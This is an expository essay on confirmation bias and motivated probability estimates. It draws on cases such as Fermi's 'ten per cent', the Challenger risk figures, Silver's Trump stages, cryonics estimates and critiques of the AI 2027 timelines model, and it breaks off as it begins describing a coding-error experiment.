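# Confirmation bias and motivated numerical estimates in communities that reason with probabilities

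## What confirmation bias and motivated estimates are

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or check evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects. A motivated estimate is a number partly influenced by the conclusion it supports, whether or not the person giving it knows this. Both are especially relevant to communities that try to settle questions with numbers. Effective altruists look for the ways of doing the most good, often by calculation. The rationalist community, a network around the forum LessWrong, tries to reason better and often attaches explicit probabilities to its beliefs. Users of public forecasting platforms publish probabilities and later compare them with what happened.

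Members of these communities know the danger, and one story they tell about it comes from physics. In early 1939, Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction some years before, wanted Enrico Fermi to take the possibility seriously. Their colleague Isidor Rabi told Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked why, Fermi conceded that there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that a ten per cent chance is not remote if it may kill you.

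Fermi gave his verdict first, then the adjective, and the number last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, retold the exchange on that site in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013). He suspects that Fermi would have said one per cent if he had foreseen the reply, or one in ten thousand if one per cent was not low enough. He grants that this may be unkind, since Fermi was a famously good estimator and may have made a proper estimate on the spot. By March, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page, separate experiments by Szilard and Fermi had confirmed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, which is what a chain reaction needs. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also tells the story.

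### Expecting an answer and wanting one

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological experiments, reserves the term for building a one-sided case without noticing. A lawyer who gathers only the evidence for her client also builds a one-sided case, but she does it on purpose. Confirmation bias can occur even when people have no reason to prefer one answer, as in a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The experimenter presents the numbers 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind them. Participants propose further triplets and learn whether each one fits. People who suspect "successive even numbers" tend to try triplets such as 8-10-12 or 20-22-24, and are told each time that they fit. But the rule may be "numbers increasing in size", which they would discover only by trying a triplet that breaks their hypothesis, such as 1-2-3.

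Wetherick objected in 1962 that a triplet alone does not show what the person was trying to do, since someone who proposes 3-5-7 may be hoping to rule a hypothesis out. Wason answered with more data, in which some participants understood falsification and many did not. The same problem comes up with estimates.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours a conclusion because the reasoner wants it to be true or wants to be seen as believing it. Nickerson treats it as the motivated form of confirmation bias. Separate names are clearer because confirmation bias comes from expectation and motivated reasoning comes from desire.

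*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) is the starting point for most later work. Kunda argued that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draw the conclusion only if they can find enough to support it. Their desire biases this search. They recall facts and apply rules that favor the conclusion, and don't notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she took from two colleagues.

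An experiment that she ran with Klein shows both the bias and its limit. Participants saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history trivia. Those who expected to play with him in a coming game rated him better at history than those who expected to play against him. But even the future opponents rated him above average, because a perfect score left them little choice. Instead, they said luck mattered more in the game and rated the average student higher. They adjusted these inputs to reach the most comfortable answer the evidence allowed. An estimate with several uncertain factors leaves plenty of room for this. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that motivated reasoning seems most common where information is ambiguous.

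Evidence for one of these biases is easy to mistake for evidence of the other. In a 1965 study, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did. They may not have wanted it to be true, or they may have always thought smoking fairly safe and doubted the report as anyone doubts a surprising claim. Psychologists call this the observational equivalence problem, because what people want to be true is usually also what they believe, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. Nor does a one-sided search prove that someone wants a particular answer, since Wason's participants searched one-sidedly with nothing at stake.

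Kunda tried to separate the effect of desire from that of prior belief by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article called the risks serious. Men, who presumably started with the same beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference. This is decent evidence that desire affected the women's judgments, although Kunda did not randomly assign how much caffeine they consumed. A 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto, described by Hutmacher and colleagues, asked participants separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study, some of them without seeing its results. Belief and desire both contributed to the bias. However, the study could not fully separate them, since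 someone may believe that a policy works because he wants it to, and a questionnaire would record that as a belief.

### Credences and how to score them

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, a reader asked what probability could justify paying for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. Another member replied with four credences:

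- at least 0.95 that preserving the brain's information preserves the mind
- 0.8 that freezing keeps that information
- 0.3 that a future society learns to recover it
- 0.2 that the company keeps him frozen and somebody chooses to revive him

The product is 0.046, or about five per cent. A rough calculation like this is called a Fermi estimate, after the same Fermi. The goal is to be within about a factor of ten of the true value. According to the EA Forum's *Fermi estimate* page, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist organisations routinely use such estimates. People also disagree about whether figures like these are better than none.

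Expected value is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its value, so a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives. A cost-effectiveness estimate compares a project's expected value with its cost. Someone who raises their estimate of the probability from one in ten to two in ten doubles the project's apparent benefit, even though the project hasn't changed.

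New evidence should move a credence according to its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose villagers tell a charity they are grateful for its programme. If they would say so 90 per cent of the time when the programme works and 30 per cent of the time when it does not, the ratio is three, and a credence of 50 per cent that it works should rise to 75. If they are polite and would say so 90 per cent of the time either way, the ratio is one and the credence should not move. Nickerson describes much of confirmation bias as asking how well the evidence fits one's hypothesis and forgetting to ask how well it would fit the alternative. Someone who makes this mistake will count the villagers' thanks as support even in the second case.

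Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 times out of 100. In the studies that Nickerson reviews, physicians, engineers and lawyers were overconfident. Weather forecasters are fairly well calibrated, and the usual explanation is that they get quick, constant feedback on their forecasts. A person who estimates the odds of revival from cryonics can expect no feedback within a lifetime.

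The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Fermi's ten per cent scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, whereas a noncommittal fifty per cent would have scored 0.25. One bad score does not prove much, since events with a ten per cent chance happen one time in ten.

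The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true credence. If she believes 70 per cent and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90 per cent to sound decisive, she can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, though this penalises her only if someone scores her forecasts.

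### Four things that people call a made-up number

"Made-up number" is a common complaint about these practices, and it runs together at least four different things.

An honest guess may be far off, but it has no particular reason to be off in one direction. For example, GiveWell (2017), an organisation that recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, says openly that its estimates rely on very limited data for some inputs, on informed guesses and on subjective value judgements.

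An estimator can also shade a guess by starting with a rough range and settling near the end that suits the conclusion. Shading is easy to confuse with adjusting an estimate, which can be proper. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that the organisation prefers to adjust individual inputs, because intuition and common sense are easier to apply to them than to the final figure. For example, GiveWell thinks it has a better idea of how much deworming could plausibly raise adult income than of how cost-effective a deworming programme ought to be. Adjusting the income figure on that basis is judgement under a declared policy. It would become shading if a wish to see deworming do well or badly influenced the size of the adjustment, and a reader couldn't tell the difference from the spreadsheet.

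People also produce numbers by working backwards from a conclusion. Yudkowsky suspects Fermi of doing this, and he describes a popular method in which people make the probability of almost anything small by listing many conditions that must all hold and leaving out the alternative routes to the same result. Nickerson gives an older example. In an 1864 book, Charles Smyth compared the measurements of the Great Pyramid in every way he could think of. He found that the base divided by the width of a casing stone equals the number of days in the year, and that the height times a billion is roughly the distance to the Sun. His arithmetic may have been correct, but the writer Martin Gardner pointed out that some matches were to be expected with so many lengths to combine and no rules for combining them.

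A person may also state a number to influence listeners, as an advocate does. Such a motive does not necessarily make the number wrong. In an experiment by Ginossar and Trope, which Kunda recounts, participants estimated the probability that a cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, as a witness had said. People usually ignore how common green cabs are. Participants asked to answer as the green company's lawyer did take this into account, and gave considerably lower estimates when green cabs were rare. A careful estimator should take it into account too, so the pretend lawyers reasoned better here than people with no side to take.

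Fermi's ten per cent could be any of the four. He may have weighed the physics and arrived at one in ten. He may have started from one in five and lowered it out of caution, settled on "nuts" and picked a figure small enough to match, or named a figure only to get Rabi to leave his office. Fermi himself might not have known which, since on Kunda's account people who reason towards a wish believe they are reasoning normally. Kunda also suggests that people can hold the same estimate but interpret it to suit their wishes, reading 60 per cent as "slightly" or "somewhat" likely. Rabi, for example, objected to the word "remote" but not to the ten per cent.

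It is equally hard to tell whether the cryonics estimate was motivated. Another commenter noticed that it left out the chance of dying in a way that leaves the brain fit to preserve. The man who made the estimate agreed at once that this mattered for someone young and healthy. A third member had looked up the statistics and found that sudden or destructive deaths made up more than half of deaths in his own age group, which would cut the estimate from five per cent to about two. The first man had already signed up for cryonics, and the omission favoured that decision, but he may simply have forgotten the factor. The commenter who caught the omission added that people overlook this factor "way too frequently".

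### Random and directional error

If that remark is right, it is more informative than the single sum. Anyone can forget a factor by accident, but accident is not a good explanation if people keep forgetting the factors that would lower an estimate and seldom forget those that would raise it.

*Fermi Estimates*, a LessWrong guide, says that overestimates and underestimates of the different parts of an estimate should roughly cancel out, especially when there are many parts. This is true of random error, which falls on both sides of the truth. Directional error tends to fall on one side, so adding more parts or more estimators repeats it instead of cancelling it out. Suppose ten people independently misjudge the costs of their own projects. If their errors are random, and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all ten make their projects look cheaper than they are is one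 in 1,024.

Even then, motive is only one possible explanation. Ten people who all relied on the same faulty survey would make the same error without wanting a particular answer. It helps to know whether the errors follow the estimators' interests, as they did in a famous case from the inquiry into the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Feynman (1987), a physicist on the presidential commission, describes asking three engineers and a manager at NASA to write down the probability that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about one in 200. The manager wrote "Cannot quantify". When Feynman pressed him for his confidence, he said 100 per cent, then "minus epsilon", a mathematical term for subtracting a tiny amount. When Feynman asked how big epsilon was, the manager said one in 100,000.

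Senior managers also told a safety officer that the risk of losing a Shuttle was one in 100,000. He wanted explosive charges on board so that ground control could destroy the Shuttle if it was about to fall on a city. He estimated the risk at about one in 100, starting from the one-in-25 failure rate of earlier rockets. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates for the loss of the vehicle and crew ran from roughly one in 100 to one in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. The Shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. That record would be unremarkable if the risk per flight were one in 100, but would have only about a one-in-a-million chance if the risk were one in 100,000.

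The managers' error was enormous, and it favored keeping the Shuttle flying. It is less clear whether desire produced it. Feynman's theory began with NASA's need to win over Congress after the Moon landings, but he admitted that many people had explained to him why it was wrong and that he could not remember their explanations. The managers may simply have known less. They told the commission that they had not heard about the trouble with the booster seals, and Feynman attributed the gap between the estimates on the four slips of paper to a difference in "information and knowledge". His visit to the group responsible for the Shuttle's onboard software supports this explanation. Engineers and managers there talked to each other, and he found none of the slipping standards he had seen elsewhere, although those managers worked for the same agency and depended on the same Congress. However, he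 does not report asking them for a probability.

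## How small adjustments add up in a calculation

The Shuttle managers' estimate of the risk of losing a vehicle was about a thousand times lower than the engineers', and the gap was obvious once somebody compared them. An error spread across many steps of a long calculation is harder to see. In the 1990s, a startup with a new medical device paid a consultant handsomely for work that included a cost-effectiveness analysis. Years later, in a comment on a blog post about conflicts of interest in science, he wrote that the company's people were honest and never pressured him. His contract let him publish without showing them the paper first. They also wined and dined him and gave him trips to nice places.

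About a decade after the relationship ended, he reread his article. He saw that nearly every time he had to choose a design or a parameter, he had slightly favored the device. The "base case" he had published was closer to a best case. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable on its own. He had missed it too, and had believed he was being objective.

This is one man's recollection, without figures, and he knew who had paid for his old choices when he judged them. We can't tell from it how common the problem is, but the arithmetic behind the problem is easy to check.

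### Eight factors, each a little high

Suppose an analyst calculates the value of a medical device by multiplying eight factors, including the number of patients, the share who use it properly, and the size and duration of the benefit. With unbiased estimates, a year of healthy life costs $120,000. If the analyst shifts each factor by 25 per cent in the device's favour, the result improves by 1.25⁸, or about six times, and a year of healthy life appears to cost about $20,000. (For a cost, which the analyst divides by, the equivalent shift is a 20 per cent cut.) An insurer that would reject the device at the higher figure might pay for it at the lower one.

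Random errors of the same size usually distort the result far less, because most of them cancel. If each of the eight factors is equally likely to be too high or too low by a ratio of 1.25, all eight errors favour the device only once in 256 times, and the result is off by a factor of 1.6 or less in 71 per cent of cases. The typical shift (one standard deviation) is a factor of about 1.9.

Random errors accumulate more slowly than directional ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows only with the square root of their number. With eight factors, the random shift is therefore a factor of 1.25 to the power of √8, or about 1.9, while the directional shift is 1.25 to the power of 8, or about 6. With sixteen factors, the random shift grows to about 2.4 and the directional shift to about 36.

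The consultant's reviewers could easily have missed the problem if they checked the factors one by one. If 25 per cent is one standard deviation of honest uncertainty about each factor, a value at least that high would turn up by chance about one time in six, so a reviewer would have no grounds to object to it. But the product of eight such values is 2.8 standard deviations too high, which should happen by chance only about once in 430 times.

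A suspiciously good total does not prove that anyone skewed the inputs. If someone estimates many projects and picks the one that looks best, the estimate for that project will probably be too high, even if they chose every input honestly. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

### Five worthless pieces of evidence

Likelihood ratios also multiply. The rule is simplest in odds, where a person multiplies the starting odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence.

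Suppose someone gives 10 per cent credence, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a charity's programme works. She then comes across five encouraging things: grateful villagers, a warm newspaper story, a confident director, a full waiting list and a donor who has renewed his grant. All five would have been just as likely if the programme did nothing, so each has a likelihood ratio of one and her credence should stay at 10 per cent. But she judges each to be twice as likely if the programme works as if it doesn't, which sounds cautious. Her credence climbs to 18 per cent, then 31, 47, 64 and finally 78.

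Five doublings multiply her odds by 32, bringing them to 32 to 9, but no single step raises her probability by more than 17 percentage points. A sceptic who made the opposite mistake, and gave each item a ratio of one half, would finish at about 0.3 per cent. Both could show their working, and none of their numbers would look obviously wrong. Hardly anyone has counted how often useless programmes have full waiting lists, so little stops a person from choosing a ratio of two instead of one.

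The same thing can happen with evidence that is worth something. Suppose the villagers' thanks do deserve a ratio of two, but the other four items are news reports that repeat those thanks. The right answer is then 18 per cent, because the reports add nothing once she knows about the thanks. She can multiply the ratios only if she judges each item given the ones before it. Most of the argument over multi-stage estimates is also about that condition.

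### Many stages and many routes

Some claims are true only if several events all happen, while others are true if any one of them does. The table shows how a modest change in the probability of each event affects the overall probability of both kinds of claim, assuming six independent events.

| Structure | Probability of each part | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Six required stages | 80% | 26% |
| Six required stages | 95% | 74% |
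| Six alternative routes | 20% | 74% |
| Six alternative routes | 5% | 26% |

Most people would find it hard to say whether an unfamiliar event has an 80 or a 95 per cent chance. Yet choosing the higher figure changes the total from "probably not" to "probably". The two halves of the table mirror each other because a claim that needs all six stages can fail at any one of them.

Yudkowsky named the misuse of stages the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, described in *Multiple stage fallacy* on the reference site Arbital, is an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination, from a "free-for-all" through the early primaries to an "endgame" at the convention. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives about 1.6 per cent, and Silver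 published a figure of 2 per cent.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25 per cent. This gap is stronger evidence against his figures than the nomination itself, because things with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen and, according to Arbital, a low figure in August may have been right. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because traders also knew by how much Trump was winning.

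The first error Yudkowsky lists is multiplying the wrong probabilities. The chance of passing all six stages is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second *given that the candidate passed the first*, and so on. In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a candidate has a deep appeal that the experts have missed. If he does, he has a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, and if not, a 30 per cent chance. At the start, the observer should therefore give him a 36 per cent chance of passing any one stage, and multiplying six of those gives 0.2 per cent. The correct answer is 5.4 per cent, about 25 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. Once the candidate has passed four stages, the observer should be 90 per cent sure that the experts are wrong and give him a 74 per cent chance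 of passing the last two, so a very low forecast in August and a high one in March can both be right.

Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky argues that people who only imagine four surprising victories change their minds less than people who see them. He adds that people avoid extreme probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence. The market's 75 per cent corresponded to chances of roughly 80 per cent for winning enough delegates and 90 per cent for then winning at the convention. A careful forecaster might have thought those figures reckless.

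The forecaster also chooses the number of stages. Someone who splits an 80 per cent stage into two equally likely parts should give each about 89 per cent. If she gives each part 80 per cent because that feels about right, the probability of the whole stage drops to 64 per cent, and she can repeat this until almost anything looks impossible. Yudkowsky notes that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. A stage may also turn out to be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage, so there was no convention fight in the sixth.

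Yudkowsky concluded that people should not reason in this way at all. His other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chances of cryonics working, which Yudkowsky called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the method was sound and that he had not made the mistakes. He had stated in a footnote that each probability assumed that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For instance, he thought simulating his brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had left out alternative routes because he thought they were negligible, and put the chance of physically reviving the frozen body, for example, at under 0.1 per cent.

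Kaufman admitted one of the faults. The first version of his model had so many categories of "other" failure that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failing for unspecified reasons. He fixed this after a reader pointed it out. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he denied being a motivated sceptic. He wrote that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that before building the model he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

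Kaufman is right that multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid and that a low result is sometimes correct. He points out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the shares who complete each step, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But those businesses can watch thousands of visitors go through every step. Nobody has watched anyone go through all the steps of cryonics, so there are no observations to correct a habit of saying 80 per cent when 95 would be right. Kaufman also says that two failures chosen by a critic don't show that the method usually fails.

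Someone who wants an event to look likely can use the same trick in reverse, by listing many routes to it and giving each a modest probability. Few people work out the total. More often they call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave the listener to assume a high total. Someone who hoped for revival could list six speculative ways it might happen, give each 5 per cent because going lower seems harsh, and arrive at 26 per cent. Kaufman had seen people suggest that being frozen, even badly, might lead to a person being copied into other universes. At probabilities like his, six such routes would add almost nothing.

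Routes can also share an obstacle. If six routes at 20 per cent all depend on the same technical breakthrough, and all succeed or fail with it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 20 per cent, not 74. Treating the routes as independent is the same mistake as counting five reports of one conversation as five pieces of evidence.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

So far only the numbers in the formula have changed, but a forecaster can also choose the formula. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. It came with a forecast of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

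The simpler of the forecast's two methods used time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is how long a task can take a human before the AI's success rate falls below, say, 80 per cent. The method started from a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that it was doubling every four and a half months. Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters, estimated that a superhuman coder would have a horizon of ten years.

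Getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes about sixteen doublings, if a working year has 2,000 hours. At a constant pace, this would take roughly six years. The forecasters gave a weight of about 40 to 45 per cent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. On that curve, the sixteen doublings take about three years, and the last takes less than a month. These figures exclude a further speed-up that the model adds for AI that helps with AI research. The 10 per cent reductions are small individually but compound, as the consultant's adjustments did.

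In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal attacked this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal showed that because each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the doublings take a total of 4.5 months divided by 0.1, or 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. That date depends on the 10 per cent figure, but not on the starting horizon or the threshold for a superhuman coder. Using 5 per cent would have given 90 months, and 20 per cent less than two years, yet the original model treated the figure as fixed.

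He then drew six curves, each with a plausible-sounding argument for trusting some of METR's eleven data points over others. The predicted arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to 2035, or never, depending on the curve and on which forecaster's threshold he used. He endorsed none of the curves. One of the six, which had three adjustable parameters, gave a horizon of a few months by 2030. He also fitted the accelerating curve to the same data with three parameters. It matched the data almost equally well, but its horizon was infinite by then.

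In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters said they liked the six curves and that the passage would have fit on their own blog. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling time to match, which would delay the date when the horizon becomes infinite. They saw "vibes" as the alternative to modelling, and thought that using both was better than using vibes alone.

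They did accept several corrections, including one to how the model calculated AI's effect on the pace of AI research. The forecasters estimated that research was already moving at 1.1 times the normal pace and expected about 8.5 times by the arrival of a superhuman coder, so the model had to fill in the values between. The code took the geometric mean of these two figures, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Both methods give the same values at the start and end. Fixing the error moved the median arrival date by nine months.

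Together, the fixes from titotal, another critic named Peter Johnson and the team itself moved this method's median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The team paid each critic $500.

A replacement model gave the forecasters even more choices. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the replacement model. Changing only the one that governs whether doublings get easier could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built an alternative with eight parameters and no accelerating curve, and it predicted that AI would do 99 per cent of the work of AI research by late 2032. This suggests that a fairly early date does not depend on the disputed curve, but a separate measurement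 would be stronger support, because Kwa took his parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around.

Even a formula with three parameters leaves a lot of room for adjustment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives a formula for estimating when coding will be fully automated, based on how many times faster engineers code with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were that engineers now worked twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a factor of 20. These values give a date of May 2028. The evidence he cited for the present speed ranged from barely above normal, in a METR study, to four times normal, in a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic. Replacing his guess of 2 with METR's upper figure of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and replacing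 it with 4 moves the date to September 2027.

This approach, the time horizons and a third method based on AI companies' revenue all gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. In a footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters grant that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm" their existing views when they picked parameters. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simplified formula before he set his values for the speed-up. He still ended up disagreeing with Kokotajlo. Lifland's final median for automated coding was January 2030, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Kokotajlo's was November 2027.

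The forecasts have moved in both directions. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4 per cent. These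 forecasters all now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

None of this shows that anyone wanted 2027 and built a model to get it. The strongest evidence for a lean is that the 2025 corrections together pushed the date back by more than two years. But titotal already expected the model's predictions to fail before examining it, and people search harder for mistakes in a result they doubt, so the errors found may not be a fair sample. At least one error weakened the forecasters' case. A bug in a graph they had publicised made its curve too steep in 2025, so new AI models seemed to support short timelines less than they would have if compared with the real forecast. Lifland's median at publication was 2030, later than either of his models gave, mostly because he thought the factors they left out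 were more likely to delay a superhuman coder than to hasten one. By November 2026, the model's forecast seemed too slow.

It also isn't clear which answer the forecasters would have wanted. An early date made their warning more urgent and their story more gripping, but they also think that superintelligence in 2027 would be extremely dangerous. They may have found the accelerating curve natural because they already expected superintelligence soon, which would be confirmation bias even if they had no preferred answer. Or they may have judged the evidence as well as anyone could. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending", but the consultant would sincerely have said the same about his device.

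## How expected results escape checking

Checking a long calculation before publishing it should catch some of the errors, but people check harder when a result looks wrong. In *Error detection bias in research*, a researcher who posts on LessWrong as neq1 described several occasions of writing a program to analyse data, getting an unexpected result, going back through the code and sometimes finding a mistake. An expected result is less likely to prompt such a search.

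An analyst runs her program and compares the result with what she expected. If it surprises her, she suspects a mistake and reads through the code. If she finds one, she fixes it and runs the program again. Once the result looks about right, she stops checking, and any remaining mistakes go into the paper.

Checking surprising results more closely than expected ones is a reasonable way to use limited time. Suppose one program in five has a serious bug, and that correct programs give a result in the expected range 90 per cent of the time, while buggy ones do so 50 per cent of the time. A surprising result then has a 56 per cent chance of coming from a buggy program, compared with 12 per cent for an expected result.

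The errors that survive checking lean towards the expected answer, even if the original errors were random. Suppose the true value is 100, the analyst expects 120, and her program has a bug that is equally likely to add 20 or subtract 20. She finds the bug 80 per cent of the time when her result is a surprising 80, but only 20 per cent of the time when it is the expected 120. Over many such analyses her average answer is 106, and four out of five of the bugs she misses push the result up. If she had found half the bugs of each kind, she would have caught just as many and her average would have been 100.

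She can bias the result by fixing real mistakes, as one of neq1's readers pointed out. If the program has two bugs, one adding 20 and the other subtracting 20, they cancel and it gives the true answer of 100. She expects 120, so she looks for bugs. If she first finds the one that subtracts, the result rises to 120 and she stops. If she first finds the one that adds, the result falls to 80 and she keeps looking until she finds the other, which returns it to 100. If she is equally likely to find either bug first, her average answer is 110.

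neq1 also describes a case in which the truth itself is surprising and a bug happens to bring the result back into the expected range. The analyst then checks casually, publishes a familiar number and misses a discovery. Another reader brought up a speech by Feynman about the physicists who measured the charge of the electron after Robert Millikan. In Feynman's telling, they looked for faults when their values were far from Millikan's and did not look so hard when they were close. (Some particle physicists now hide their results from themselves while they debug.)

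### Reasons gathered after the conclusion

An analyst who checks only surprising results can still change her mind, unlike someone who fixes the answer first and then collects reasons for it. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) illustrates the second case with two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs give some evidence of which box it is, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on a box with a diamond. A clever arguer offers his services to whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B hires him. He writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B and leaves out those that favour box A.

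Suppose an advocate is hired to argue that box B, one of two boxes, contains a diamond, and he writes that conclusion at the bottom of a page before adding any arguments. The arguments he then writes above it don't make it more likely to be true. He would have written the same conclusion wherever the diamond was, so his conclusion has a likelihood ratio of one. (Yudkowsky allows that it may carry some information if, for example, owners with a better case are more willing to pay for an advocate.) Someone who is curious would first list the signs on both boxes and then work out a probability, perhaps 85 per cent for box B. Her number is evidence about the diamond because she would have written a different one if the signs had been different.

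The arguer's reasons may all be true, and a listener can learn from them if she allows for how he chose them. Suppose ten independent signs each point to the right box 60 per cent of the time, and he truthfully reports five that favour box B. A listener who ignores how he chose them multiplies her odds by 1.5 five times, which raises her probability for box B from 50 to 88 per cent. If she knows there were ten signs, she can work out that the other five favoured box A, and she should stay at 50 per cent.

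Most real estimates fall between the arguer's and the curious person's. A commenter on the essay gave the example of someone who starts with an estimate of 65 when an unbiased answer would be 45, then lowers it to 55 after seeing the evidence. The estimate responds to the evidence, but not enough. *Against the Bottom Line* (2012), a reply on LessWrong, objects that people normally reach a conclusion by intuition, look for reasoning to support it, and then check that reasoning. On this view, bias is most harmful during the check.

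I think both can be right.

Someone may write down 20 per cent on instinct and look for reasons afterwards. The number is still informative if she would have changed it after finding that her reasons were bad.

Yudkowsky meant the essay as a warning about one's own thinking and cautioned against using it to dismiss opponents. A paid advocate can still be right, for example when saying that the sun is shining.

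A month later, in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007), Yudkowsky discussed how people decide when to stop looking. House buyers have to decide when they have seen enough houses, as researchers do with evidence. Someone who likes the current answer has a motive to stop, while someone who dislikes it has a motive to ask for more evidence, which looks like a virtue.

Yudkowsky's example is R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher argued that a gene might predispose people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. He smoked, and tobacco firms employed him as a consultant, but Yudkowsky says only that "maybe" this influenced him.

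Yudkowsky suggests considering how hard the missing evidence would be to gather. He is suspicious when someone stops at a comfortable conclusion while plenty of evidence is still quick and easy to get, or when someone dislikes the evidence so far and asks for more that would be slow and difficult to get.

Experimenters can also make real data look better than they are by stopping when they get the result they want. One commenter mentioned Lazzarini, who estimated pi by dropping needles on a surface ruled with parallel lines and counting how often they crossed a line. He got pi right to six decimal places. According to the commenter, Lazzarini dropped the needles in batches of a size that could produce the fraction 355/113, which is very close to pi, and stopped as soon as his estimate equaled it.

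### A test on job applicants

Coding mistakes are common enough that it matters if researchers check expected results less than unexpected ones. One large replication project found such mistakes in a quarter of recent studies from twelve leading economics and political science journals. Ferman and Finamor (2025) cite that figure in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* and describe an experiment on people applying for research posts at the World Bank. Their September draft covers 1,036 applicants, and the August draft covered 1,065 with almost the same results.

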